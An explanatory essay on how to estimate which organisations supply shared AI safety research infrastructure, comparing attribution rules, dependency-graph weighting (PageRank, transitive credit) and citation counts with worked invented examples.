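# Measuring who supplies shared AI safety research infrastructure

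## What shared safety infrastructure is and what supplying it means

AI safety research studies how AI systems can fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Much of this work relies on common tools. A team that wants to look inside a language model, or test whether it will help with a cyberattack, usually starts from software that somebody else wrote and gave away. Shared safety infrastructure means the tools, services and released artefacts that are available to AI safety researchers outside the organisation that made them.

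Six groups supply shared safety infrastructure: frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI), governments, nonprofits, universities, other companies and volunteers. No published study appears to estimate what share of the infrastructure as a whole comes from each group. The closest is an interview study by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell at MIT, who asked 23 people about open-source machine learning software in general. They explain why companies pay for such software but don't give figures for how much each supplier contributes. Anyone who wants an estimate has to build one from partial records, such as citations, code histories and grant databases, and the result depends heavily on how they define "supply".

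### Four kinds of infrastructure

TransformerLens is a code library, a collection of ready-made functions that other programs can call. It is used for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms a model learned in training. The library loads more than 9,000 openly available language models and exposes their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Researchers can record, edit or remove activations while the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic and modelled its core features on Garcon, an Anthropic tool. Anthropic built Garcon for its own researchers, so it falls outside the definition of shared infrastructure, however influential it was.

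TransformerLens is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone read, use, change and pass on the code. The code is kept in a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of changes to them. The repository is hosted on GitHub, where every repository belongs to a named account. Each change is recorded as a commit, with an author name, an email address and a date. Most users never open the repository. They use the command `pip install transformer_lens` to install a package, which is a bundled release of the code that a public index distributes under a fixed name. The maintainers of TransformerLens, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, review changes, fix faults and publish new versions.

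Evaluation suites are the second kind. An evaluation tests an AI model with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect Evals is a collection of evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) started in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. The tests run on Inspect AI, a separate software framework that UK AISI had already released. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* argues for sharing tests because organisations used to keep their own versions in-house, which duplicated work and meant they missed out on peer review. Researchers can now run even the elaborate tests of AI agents with a single command. The *Inspect Evals* documentation groups the tests under headings that include safeguards, scheming, cybersecurity, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so a good part of the suite measures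 general capability rather than safety specifically. The suite still meets the definition because safety researchers can use it, but a narrower definition would exclude some of the tests.

A hosted service runs on the supplier's computers, and researchers use it over the internet. One example is Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes its search tools, its catalogue of explanations for individual model features, and a programming interface for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Lin also released the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, so anyone can run a private copy.

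The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) supplies a more expensive resource, shared access to large models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues point out in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load, which few academic groups have. With their library NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code and adds the argument `remote=True`. NNsight turns the code into a graph of the requested changes to the model and sends it to NDIF. NDIF runs the experiment on a copy of the model that many users share and returns the results the researcher asked to save.

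The fourth kind is released model components, which are the least like software. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a recognisable concept. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models and released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained networks. The Google DeepMind team used over 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the later Gemma 3 family and took about 110 petabytes of storage. The company says that, to its knowledge, this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

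Researchers often use several kinds of infrastructure at once. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives instructions for loading the components with SAELens, an open-source library from outside Google, and the public demo runs on Neuronpedia. Google paid for the training, but the release would be harder to use without tools that Google does not run.

### Why measure the supply

Economists call a good "public" when one more user costs little or nothing, or when the supplier cannot practically exclude those who do not pay. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that the members of an alliance will supply too little of such a good, and that the larger members, meaning those that place a higher absolute value on it, will bear a disproportionate share of the cost. In their simplest case, Big Atlantis wants more defence than Little Atlantis, and both can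 buy it at the same price. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. The pattern in NATO was less extreme. Across 14 members in the mid-1960s, the rank correlation between national income and the percentage of it spent on defence was .490, statistically significant but moderate, and Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent the second-highest percentage. Zeckhauser has since written that the pattern holds in many other settings, including the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia had to make the deepest production cuts.

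The claim that large labs bear the burden of supplying the common tools of safety research, or fail to bear it, has the same form and needs a defensible number. That number has to compare a group's share of the supply with its share of the benefit. If frontier labs supplied 30% of the infrastructure, the burden would be heavy if they got 10% of the benefit and light if they got 60%. Labs also may not be "large" in the relevant sense, since a lab that can build private tools may place a low value on shared ones. Private returns complicate the comparison further, because Olson and Zeckhauser expected the imbalance to shrink where contributors also gain something for themselves. E-International Relations reports that later critics stress the influence and defence-industry business that large allies get from their spending. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found similar motives among large companies,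 which fund open machine-learning tools to recruit staff, gain indirect control over the direction of the field and make their existing capabilities more valuable.

### Five meanings of "supplier"

In an invented example, a doctoral student at a university writes the first version of a library called ProbeKit. Two engineers at a frontier lab rewrite it and publish the paper that users cite. A nonprofit then takes over the daily work of reviewing changes and publishing releases, and a government institute pays for that work under a contract. The repository remains in the GitHub account of a small software company that offered to host it early on.

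| Meaning of "supplier" | Who gets the credit | Supplier of ProbeKit |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Whoever started the tool | University |
| Authors' employer | The organisation where the cited authors worked | Frontier lab |
| Maintainer | Whoever reviews changes and publishes releases | Nonprofit |
| Payer | Whoever funds the work | Government institute |
| Owner | Whoever controls the repository | Software company |

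All five answers are correct, so someone could make frontier labs look generous or stingy by choosing which row to cite. The right row depends on the question. The payer matters most if the concern is what happens when a government cuts its budget. The owner matters most if the concern is that a company might close off a tool, because the owner can change who has access to the repository. The initiator is probably the best of the five for showing where new ideas for tools come from, though the student's supervisor or a previous employer may also deserve some of the credit.

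Real tools are nearly as hard to attribute. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) lists the institute in its "author" field, but its description names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. A script that reads only the author field would credit the whole suite to the British government. The account that owns TransformerLens is named after the project and, in a copy from May 2024, has no public members, so the owner rule alone doesn't identify any outside organisation. Even under a single meaning of "supply", a tool can have several suppliers. Allaire counted over 50 contributors to Inspect AI in its first months, including frontier labs and other governments' safety institutes, although UK AISI created the framework.

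Two of the rows have further problems. If an author wrote the tool in a personal capacity, outside their job duties and not on their employer's behalf, the employer may have had nothing to do with it. The payer may be an intermediary that passes on other people's money.

### Stock and flow

A supplier's share also depends on the period measured. The stock is everything that suppliers have put into a tool up to a given date, and the flow is what they add in one year. Suppose a university spent 8,000 hours on a tool and then stopped, and a nonprofit has worked on it for 1,000 hours in each of the two years since. The university has supplied 80% of the stock but none of this year's flow.

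A plain sum of hours probably flatters the university, because old work loses value as maintainers rewrite it and as the models it served fall out of use. One remedy comes from the way economists measure physical capital. It takes a fraction δ off the old stock each year before adding the new work:

$$\text{stock}(k,t) = (1-\delta)\,\text{stock}(k,t-1) + \text{flow}(k,t)$$

Here k is the supplier and t is the year. With δ at 0.25, the university's 8,000 hours shrink to 4,500 after two years, the nonprofit's hours come to 1,750, and the university's share of the stock drops from 80% to 72%. No value of δ is obviously correct for research software, so it is better to report the stock under more than one value and to report the flow separately.

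Released components show the gap between stock and flow. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the team's largest release so far and mentions in passing that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. A tally of the stock taken just afterwards would include a great deal of recent work from the lab, but it would be a poor guide to what the lab will supply next.

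Evaluation suites need steady upkeep. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) draws lessons from the first eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, which by then held more than 70 evaluations. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request written when the nonprofit ran the suite, says that upkeep involved covering the tests that safety researchers need, keeping them reliable, and answering users and outside contributors quickly. The project has since restricted contributions, and according to the UK AI Security Institute package page it now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can still report faults or list tests that they host elsewhere. The change doesn't affect the work volunteers have already contributed, but it limits how they can contribute more.

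### The share formula

Once the estimator has chosen a meaning of "supplier" and a period, the share of supplier k is a weighted sum over all tools i:

$$S(k) = \sum_i w(i) \times a(i,k)$$

The tool weight w(i) is how much tool i counts in the total, and the weights sum to 1. The attribution share a(i,k) is the fraction of tool i that the estimator assigns to supplier k. Each tool's attribution shares also sum to 1, with an "unknown" category where records are incomplete, so the overall shares of all suppliers, including "unknown", sum to 100%.

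If ProbeKit has a tool weight of 0.05, switching from the owner rule to the authors' employer rule changes a(i,k) for frontier labs from 0 to 1 and raises their total by five percentage points, even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

The sum depends on which tools are chosen for the list. Nearly all of this infrastructure rests on general-purpose software. PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks developed by Meta's researchers, accounted for 62% of publicly accessible paper implementations in June 2022, according to figures that Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell cite. Safety researchers use it every day. If it is listed and weighted by how much they use it, it may outweigh every tool made for safety research, and the sum would then mostly measure who supplies machine learning as a whole.

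The two halves of the formula are estimated from different records. For w, the records are dependencies and citations. A dependency is a piece of software that another piece needs to run. The package page of Inspect Evals lists fifteen, including Inspect AI and the numerical library NumPy. A tool that many others need, or that many papers cite, gets a high weight. Both records measure use, but the alliance argument is about cost. A small library that one person wrote in a month can have more users than a set of components that took a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Comparing burdens would require weighting tools by what they cost to make, which suppliers seldom publish.

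Repository ownership, funding records and commits help estimate who supplies shared infrastructure. Ownership shows who owns the repository, funding records show who paid, and commits show who wrote and maintains the code, if someone can match the names and email addresses to employers. Commits suit libraries and evaluation suites fairly well, but they are a bad measure for something like Gemma Scope, where the main contribution was computing time and the code history would show little of it.

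Acknowledgments, where authors thank those who helped, provide evidence about both w and a. Authors who thank a tool's developers give evidence that they used the tool, which bears on w, while developers who thank a funder or an adviser give evidence that bears on a. Lin, for instance, thanks three individuals, three funds and OpenAI's Superalignment team for their part in Neuronpedia. The list gives no amounts, so an estimator calculating attribution shares has to decide how to divide the credit among these seven and Lin himself.

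## Dependency graphs

A dependency graph is a network with an arrow from each piece of software to each piece it needs to run. It can be built from researchers' code, which shows when an experiment uses somebody else's library. The graph can help estimate w, the weight of each tool in the total, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit for a tool among its suppliers.

No published graph of this kind appears to exist for AI safety research. The closest precedent comes from biomedicine. *Biomedical Open Source Software* (Nesbitt, Veytsman et al., 2024) linked papers to the software they mention, and then to the packages that software needs. The aim was to find "Nebraska" packages, which research depends on but few researchers have heard of. The name comes from a cartoon in which all modern infrastructure rests on a project maintained by one unknown person in Nebraska.

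### Building the graph

An estimator must first decide whose use counts. One can collect AI safety papers and follow the links to their code, or search GitHub with filters. Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries Shaping Open Source Projects and Communities*, plan to study how open-source projects adopt AI libraries, and will keep only repositories with at least 50 stars (roughly, user bookmarks), three contributors and some activity in the past six months. Those filters suit long-lived projects but would probably exclude most of the code behind safety papers, which one or two people write and then stop updating after publication. Starting from papers is better here, although it misses research that nobody writes up.

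The next step is to find out which packages each repository uses. A requirement file, such as `requirements.txt`, lists the packages to install before running the code. An import statement, such as `import transformer_lens`, loads a package inside the code itself. The two often differ, because authors leave old packages in the file and forget to add ones already installed on their machines. Import statements are better evidence of use, but a program can load a library and never call it. *Software and Dependencies in Research Citation Graphs* (Druskat, 2019) describes a tool called duecredit that records which parts of a Python program run. This would show what one experiment used, but doing it for every paper means rerunning every analysis, which Nesbitt and colleagues considered "probably prohibitively difficult" for their collection.

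Matching packages by name can also produce errors. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) counts imports across 798,669 Python files and lists `typing` second and `logging` fifth among the most used packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public index for Python. Both come with Python, so hardly anyone needs to install them. Nesbitt and colleagues had a worse mismatch. Their clearest example of a Nebraska package was velvet, a Python package for signal processing, but the papers that mentioned "velvet" meant a genome assembler of the same name, written mostly in C. The same could happen with safety tools, since a careless search could mistake Python's standard `inspect` module for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI, which researchers import as `inspect_ai`.

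The estimator then looks up what each package needs, what those packages need, and so on until it finds no new packages. A transitive dependency is software that a project needs only because something else it uses needs it. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports that, across 378,573 PyPI packages, the average package has 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. The transitive figure includes repeats because several routes through the graph can lead to the same package. One package, `zope.interface`, occurs about 2.5 million times, an average of more than six times per package in the study. An estimator has to remove these repeats to count users rather than routes.

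Nesbitt and colleagues used the latest version of every package as of October 2023, so an old paper could end up with dependencies that a library added years after it was published. Using the release that was current when each paper came out would be more accurate. They also included optional packages and packages that developers need only for testing or documentation, which can inflate the importance of testing tools. An estimate of research use should probably leave these out.

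### Counting dependents

The simplest tool weight is a dependent count, the number of papers that use a tool. An invented example has four papers and four tools. Developers built S to train sparse autoencoders and L to read a model's activations, both for safety research. H is a general library of language models, and T is a general framework for neural networks. Paper P1 imports L, P2 imports L and S, P3 imports S, and P4 imports H. S depends on L, L depends on H, and H depends on T.

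| Tool | Papers that import it | Papers that need it directly or transitively |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 4 |
| T | 0 | 4 |

The safety tools, S and L, lead on direct imports, but H and T lead when transitive dependencies are also counted. If the counts are used as weights, the safety tools get 80% of the total on direct counts (4 of 5) and 38% on transitive counts (5 of 13). If a nonprofit had made S and L and a company had made H and T, each could cite a count that made it the main supplier.

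Direct counts show what researchers chose to use, while transitive counts show how many papers would be affected if a tool stopped working. But transitive counts ignore distance, so T gets as much credit from P3, four steps away, as it would from a paper about T.

### PageRank

PageRank handles distance by passing importance along the arrows and shrinking it at each step. Sergey Brin and Larry Page devised it to rank web pages, and it works the same way for packages. A package scores highly if many packages need it, or if a few important ones do:

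$$\text{PR}(i) = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_{j \to i} \frac{\text{PR}(j)}{n(j)}$$

N is the number of packages, the sum runs over every package j that needs i, and n(j) is the number of packages that j needs. The constant α, usually 0.85, sets how much importance moves along the arrows. On the four invented tools alone, PageRank gives S 12%, L 21%, H 30% and T 37%, after rescaling the scores to sum to 100%.

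PageRank can find useful work that direct counts overlook. OpenAlex's *Let's value the software that powers science* introduced Depsy, an early system for tracking research software. It includes the example of BradleyTerry2, a statistical package for the R language. Only 8 projects reused BradleyTerry2 directly, but one of them was heavily reused, so the package got a very high PageRank score.

PageRank's (1−α)/N term is a problem for measuring research use because it gives every package the same initial importance, even if no safety paper has used it. Adding papers to the graph helps, but PageRank also divides each paper's influence by its total outgoing weight, so a highly cited paper contributes no more than an obscure one. Nesbitt and colleagues wanted well-cited papers to count for more, so they chose a measure that the statistician Leo Katz published in 1953, which lets papers add importance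 in proportion to their citations. However, a single famous paper can dominate this measure. For example, velvet scored 0.053 with citation weights and 0.007 without them.

Tsakpinis and Pretschner (2025), in *Analyzing the Usage of Donation Platforms for PyPI Libraries*, gathered 586,866 packages on PyPI and the 1,433,490 dependencies between them. Only 79,714 packages, about 14% of the total, had another package depending on them. The study used PageRank to identify important packages and checked whether they linked to a donation page. Such links appeared for 6.0% of all packages, 14.3% of the top tenth by PageRank, and at least 56% of packages serving as direct dependencies. A supplier's share of safety tools could change just as much if the estimator counted only the tools that others rely on instead of counting every tool once.

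Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, compared PageRank with a measure of where extra maintenance would do the most good. Their graph had 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies. Each package for which they could find a code repository got a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on recent activity there. The impact of changing package p's score is

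$$E(p) = \Delta m(p) \times R(p)$$

where Δm(p) is the change in the score and R(p) is the number of packages that need p directly or transitively, including p itself. They simulated raising every score to 10 and, separately, dropping every score to 0. A set of 730 packages, 0.1% of the index, accounted for about 80% of the total impact in each case.

PageRank's top 730 packages included 425 from that set. Tsakpinis and colleagues report the overlap as 41%, the number of shared packages divided by the number of distinct packages across the two lists. The shared packages make up 58% of each list, so the lists agree more than a reader might assume from the 41% figure. The full rankings agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for improvements and 0.28 for declines.

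This is weak evidence against using PageRank to measure supply. Some of the disagreement comes from Δm, which is zero for a package that already scores 10. A well-maintained library would therefore get no weight in the improvement scenario, even if every safety researcher used it. That makes sense when deciding where to send help, but not when measuring who has already provided it. The concentration result is more relevant, because if 0.1% of packages account for most of the modelled impact on PyPI, a ranking of the whole index will mostly be about general software.

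Download counts are an imperfect alternative to dependency graphs. Tsakpinis and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between download counts and PageRank, and PyPI dropped the counts from its official infrastructure partly because automated downloads and caching distort them.

### Transitive credit

Daniel Katz proposed transitive credit in *Citation and Attribution of Digital Products* (2013). In *Transitive Credit as a Means to Address Social and Technological Concerns* (2014), he argued that it could reward people who develop things other than papers. Katz and Smith described a machine-readable version in *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD* (2014). Whoever registers a paper or software also registers a credit map, which divides 100% of the credit among the authors, the people they thank and the products they used.

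In one example, the lead developer of a software package gets 50% of the credit for it, two other developers get 20% and 10%, and four libraries get 5% each. The package gets 25% of the credit for a paper, so the lead developer gets half of that, or 12.5%, and each library gets 1.25%.

The scheme depends on authors registering these weights, but no general system exists for this. *Software Citation Implementation Challenges* (2019) calls transitive credit a valuable idea but treats it as out of scope for citation. An estimator can approximate the missing credit maps with a constant, d. Each tool keeps a fraction 1−d of the credit it receives and passes d to the tools it depends on, in equal parts. Katz and Smith did not propose this simplification. Their example package passes 20% of its credit to its libraries, which would be d = 0.2, but they chose that number for illustration.

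If each paper has one unit of credit and splits it equally among its direct imports, the credit that reaches tool i is

$$c(i) = b(i) + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{c(j)}{n(j)}$$

where b(i) is the credit that comes straight from papers. The formula resembles PageRank, with d in the role of α, but all the credit now enters through papers. The tool weight w(i) is the credit the tool keeps, (1−d) × c(i), divided by the number of papers. A tool with no dependencies keeps everything that reaches it.

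In the invented example with d at 0.5, S and L each start with 1.5 units from papers and H starts with 1. S keeps 0.75 and passes 0.75 to L, which then has 2.25. L keeps 1.125 and passes 1.125 to H, which then has 2.125. H keeps half of that and passes the other half to T. Together, S and L keep 1.875 of the 4 units, or 47%.

| Tool | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30.0% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
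| L | 36.0% | 28.1% | 13.5% |
| H | 27.2% | 26.6% | 15.8% |
| T | 6.8% | 26.6% | 63.2% |
| S and L together | 66.0% | 46.9% | 21.0% |

The nonprofit behind S and L could therefore be the source of two-thirds of the infrastructure or a fifth of it. The dependency records show that S needs L, but not how much of S's usefulness comes from L, so d could be any value between 0 and 1.

Druskat extends the idea by putting software versions and their dependencies into the same citation graph as papers. Where a package has no citation data, he suggests recovering its dependencies from requirement files and import statements. He objects to giving every dependency the same small weight, because one program might be a thin wrapper around a library while another calls a single function from it and relies on many other libraries. He proposes basing the weights on how often a program calls each dependency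 and how complex the calls are, but leaves this to later work.

Call counts would distinguish the wrapper from the occasional user, but they measure activity rather than value. A program might write to its log a million times and load a language model once, even though only the model is essential to the experiment. Until someone finds a better basis for d, it is more honest to report the shares under several values of d.

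### Separating safety tools from general software

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from H and T. At d = 0.8, T receives 63% of all credit although no paper imports it. Real general-purpose layers have an even bigger advantage, because researchers also import them directly. Of the 798,669 files covered by *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection*, 22.5% import NumPy and 16.6% import PyTorch. PyTorch's share is probably much higher among safety repositories, since so many of them work with neural networks.

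There is a decent case for including these layers. TransformerLens can't run without PyTorch, and neither can most experiments safety researchers want to do. Someone worried about a supplier withdrawing should care about PyTorch at least as much as about any specialised tool. Leaving it out also gives the makers of thin wrappers full credit for work done mostly by the software underneath.

In measuring who supplies safety infrastructure, it seems better to exclude general-purpose software such as PyTorch by default, and to report a second figure that includes it for readers who care about resilience. PyTorch would exist if nobody studied AI safety, and one more safety researcher using it adds almost no work for its developers. Counting the whole framework as a contribution to safety research would credit them with work they did for other reasons. Including it would also leave no natural place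 to stop, since PyTorch itself depends on the Python language, compilers and operating systems.

Citation guidance partly settles which dependencies to count. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers cite the packages they use directly, plus any foundational dependency that played a "distinctive or dominant role" in the results. It normally excludes compilers and operating systems, and it describes citing every transitive dependency as impractical. But it also notes that astronomers are often expected to cite NumPy when they use it substantially. Applied to a dependency graph, this guidance would therefore remove the deepest layers and keep PyTorch.

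A more mechanical rule compares how common a tool is in safety research with how common it is elsewhere. Suppose 80% of files in safety repositories import PyTorch and 10% import ProbeKit, the invented library from earlier, while 0.01% of Python files in general import ProbeKit. PyTorch, which 16.6% of Python files in general import, is then about 5 times as common in safety research as elsewhere, and ProbeKit is 1,000 times as common. A cut-off at 50 would separate the two. The rule would be less helpful for tools such as NNsight, which serve interpretability researchers whether or not they work on safety, and the estimator would still have to judge these by hand.

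The order of the steps also matters. The estimator can let credit flow through the full graph and discard the part that H and T keep, or delete H and T first. If H and T have already gone, L has nothing to pass credit to and keeps all of it. These are L's shares of the credit that remains, with S getting the rest:

| d | Discard H and T afterwards | Delete H and T first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
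| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 90% |

Discarding them afterwards is fairer, because S and L then lose the same fraction of the credit they receive. It also makes d much less important. L's share varies by about 10 percentage points over the range, whereas the combined share of S and L in the full graph varied by 45. A clear boundary therefore removes much of the arbitrariness in transitive credit, but drawing it requires a judgement about which tools to leave out.

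### What happens when money follows the score

The tea protocol is a blockchain system that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency. The rewards depend partly on teaRank, a score based in part on the dependency network. A developer can raise the score by publishing bogus packages that list the real one as a dependency. Many people did something similar on npm, the main public index for JavaScript packages. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes packages with no useful function, each with a file linking it to a blockchain wallet. Some of the packages depended on one another in circles. Sonatype, a software security company, had reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024, and Amazon's researchers had found ten times as many by November 2025.

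Fake packages ranked highly. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) reports a manual check of packages on tea's test network. Most of the highest-scoring projects had either disappeared from npm or been replaced by the security placeholder that npm puts up when it removes a package.

Nobody pays safety researchers by dependency score, so there is little reason to expect this kind of spam among their tools today, though that could change if a funder adopted such a score. Starting the credit from papers offers some protection. A fake package that no paper imports neither receives credit nor passes any on, so an attacker would also need to invent papers or research repositories. Circular dependencies are another warning sign. Nesbitt and colleagues found that about 10% of packages in the ecosystems they studied were in such loops, but they found none among the packages mentioned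 in papers and their dependencies.

Developers can also shift the numbers unintentionally. Suppose the maker of L splits it into two packages, one of which depends on the other. With d at 0.5, the maker now keeps 75% of the credit that reaches L instead of 50%, and the combined share of S and L rises from 47% to 61%. An estimator should therefore treat packages from the same project as one tool.

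Deep Funding, a scheme for funding the open-source software that the Ethereum blockchain platform depends on, sets the weights differently. Jurors compare two dependencies of the same project and judge which one contributed more, and by how much. A jury can't compare every pair in a large graph, so competitors submit models that assign a weight to each arrow, and the organisers favour the models that best match the jurors' answers.

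Human comparisons could supply the information that dependency records lack. A juror might estimate that a quarter of S's value to researchers comes from L, which would put d at 0.25 for that arrow. In a small field, a panel of researchers could compare every pair of tools without any models, since thirty safety tools make only 435 pairs. But jurors know the tools they use and may never have heard of the ones those tools depend on, so a panel could easily repeat the neglect of Nebraska packages that the graph was meant to correct. Jurors who work for a supplier might also favour its tools.

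### What the graph misses

Some software never reaches a package index. The three indexes that Nesbitt and colleagues used covered at most 17% of the software in their collection of mentions, while GitHub covered 64%. The gap is probably smaller in AI safety, where most people write in Python, but plenty of research code still exists only as a repository that others download. Searching installation instructions for repository addresses can find some of this code. Copied code is harder to trace, because pasting 200 lines from another project creates no dependency, and neither the requirements file nor the import statements will show where the lines came from.

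Researchers do a lot of exploratory interpretability work in notebooks, which mix code with text and results. They often install packages with a command inside the notebook and provide no requirements file, so a program that reads only ordinary Python files will miss these packages. Extracting the code from each notebook before scanning it solves this problem.

The graph also poorly represents tools that let users choose between libraries. According to SourcePulse's *SAELens*, SAELens integrates deeply with TransformerLens but also supports Hugging Face's Transformers library and NNsight. A standard dependency list cannot show that a researcher needs only one of these. If SAELens lists TransformerLens as a requirement, the graph will credit TransformerLens even when people use SAELens with another library.

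Dependency graphs undercount the use of hosted services. A researcher who explores a model's features on Neuronpedia's website may write no code. An experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric leaves an import statement for NNsight, the library that sends the job, so whoever pays for the computers gets no credit in the graph. An estimator could search code for the `remote=True` argument or ask the operators for usage figures.

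Dependency graphs also miss the use of model weights. A researcher can load Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope through SAELens, an outside library, by passing the release's name as a string. The graph then records a dependency on SAELens but not on Gemma Scope. As a result, it will understate frontier labs' contributions wherever they mainly supply trained components. Searching code for the names of known releases would recover much of this use.

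Private use is the hardest gap to fill. Frontier labs and government institutes don't publish much of their research code, so a public graph can't show how heavily they rely on shared tools. A lab that ran TransformerLens in a thousand unpublished experiments would look the same as one that had never used it. The missing data distorts the weights, because a tool used widely inside labs but little outside them will look minor. It matters even more for the comparison of burdens, because it hides much of the benefit that labs and governments get.

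## Citation counts

Researchers can cite a website or a set of model weights as easily as a code library, so citations capture some use that a dependency graph misses. They help set each tool's weight, w, and they include authors' names, so the authors' employers can receive the attribution share, a.

### How a tool comes to be cited

Some developers publish a paper about their tool, and users cite that. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did this for NNsight, and the developers of Interpreto, another interpretability library, use its *Citation* page to ask users to cite their paper. Other developers, including those of TransformerLens, ask users to copy a software entry, which is a reference to the code itself with a title, author, year and web address. Many researchers only name the tool in their text or link to its repository, and citation counts miss these mentions.

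Conference rules favour tools that have papers. The ACL Rolling Review checklist for authors in natural language processing contains the instruction to "cite the original paper that produced the code package or dataset". NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses nearly the same words in its checklist, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) reproduces. Neither checklist forbids citing software directly, but a tool without a paper doesn't fit the instruction.

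Authors also differ in which software they cite. *Iteration Head* (2024), a study of how language models reason step by step, answered "yes" when the checklist asked whether it had properly credited the code it used. It added, "We didn't cite everything", and explained that it had cited PyTorch but not Python or CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia's chips.

### What a count loses

To count citations, an estimator collects safety papers, gets their reference lists from a database, and counts the references to each tool. Each step leaves out some uses of the tools.

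The collection is incomplete because much safety research appears only as blog posts, which citation databases tend to miss. The TransformerLens documentation lists eight pieces of research that used the library, and two of them are posts, one on Nanda's website and one on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Preprints can inflate the count, because a paper may appear both as a preprint and in conference proceedings, and an estimator who keeps both records counts one use twice.

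Databases also handle software entries badly. Schindler, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-level analysis of data quality for formal software citation*, checked references from biomedical articles against two large databases, using records they gathered in August 2022. Semantic Scholar lacked 22.9% of the references that pointed directly to software (36 of 157), but only 1.1% of those that pointed to papers about software (4 of 382). Crossref lacked 5.2% and 0.3%, respectively. Of the references to software and manuals that Semantic Scholar did hold, about a quarter had duplicate entries. Some records also omitted authors. One article cited Praat, a speech-analysis program, and named its two developers, Boersma and Weenink, but Semantic Scholar's record kept only Boersma and added the wrong year. An estimator who used that record to divide credit by author would leave out Weenink's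 employer.

A tool's citations may also be split among several records. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) describes earlier work on lme4, a statistical package whose users cited more than ten different objects in over a hundred inconsistent forms. Counting only one of those objects captured about half the citations. NNsight has the same problem on a smaller scale. The *Citation* page for mlxterp, a related library, includes NNsight as a suggested additional citation, but the entry is for software and has a different title from the NNsight paper. A database could easily treat the two as separate works.

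A single citation can also cover resources that an estimator would want to count separately. The NNsight paper describes both the library and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs experiments on large models using shared computers. A citation to the paper doesn't show whether the researcher used only the library or the service as well.

The losses can be written as

$$\text{count}(i) = u(i) \times p(i) \times q(i)$$

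where u(i) is the number of safety papers that use tool i, p(i) is the fraction of those papers that formally cite it, and q(i) is the fraction of those citations that the database keeps and matches to the right tool. If p × q were the same for every tool, the missing citations would do no harm, because each tool's share of the total would stay the same. The trouble comes when the losses are unequal.

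In this invented example, A and B have the same number of users. The values of p are also invented, but q is based on the Semantic Scholar figures.

| | A, cited through a paper | B, cited through a software entry |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Papers that cite it | 60 | 30 |
| Citations left in the database | 59 | 23 |
| Share of the remaining citations | 72% | 28% |

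A gets more than twice the weight of B, although researchers use them equally. Most of the gap comes from p, which switching databases can't fix.

### How much use goes uncited

The usual benchmark is Howison and Bullard's (2015) study of biology, *Software in the scientific literature*, which looked for every mention of software in 90 articles and found that only 31% to 43% of mentions involved a formal citation. According to *Understanding progress in software citation*, about 43% of mentions were informal (mostly just a name), 39% appeared in bibliographies, and most of the rest followed the style that biologists use for laboratory instruments. Part of the explanation may be that, according to Mockus, only 18% of the packages included a request for citation.

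Van-Lane and colleagues report that larger studies since then have found lower rates, between 16% and 25%. These rates suggest that the 2015 figure wasn't unusually low, but they don't prove that practice has got worse, because the studies covered different journals and used different methods. When authors did cite something, 84% to 89% of their citations were to an article rather than the software.

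These rates probably still overstate how often software is cited, because they leave out software that authors never mention. Mockus describes a study in which Howison and Herbsleb used 28 interviews to trace the software behind three papers in physics, structural biology and microbiology. They found essential infrastructure that scientists used routinely but never cited.

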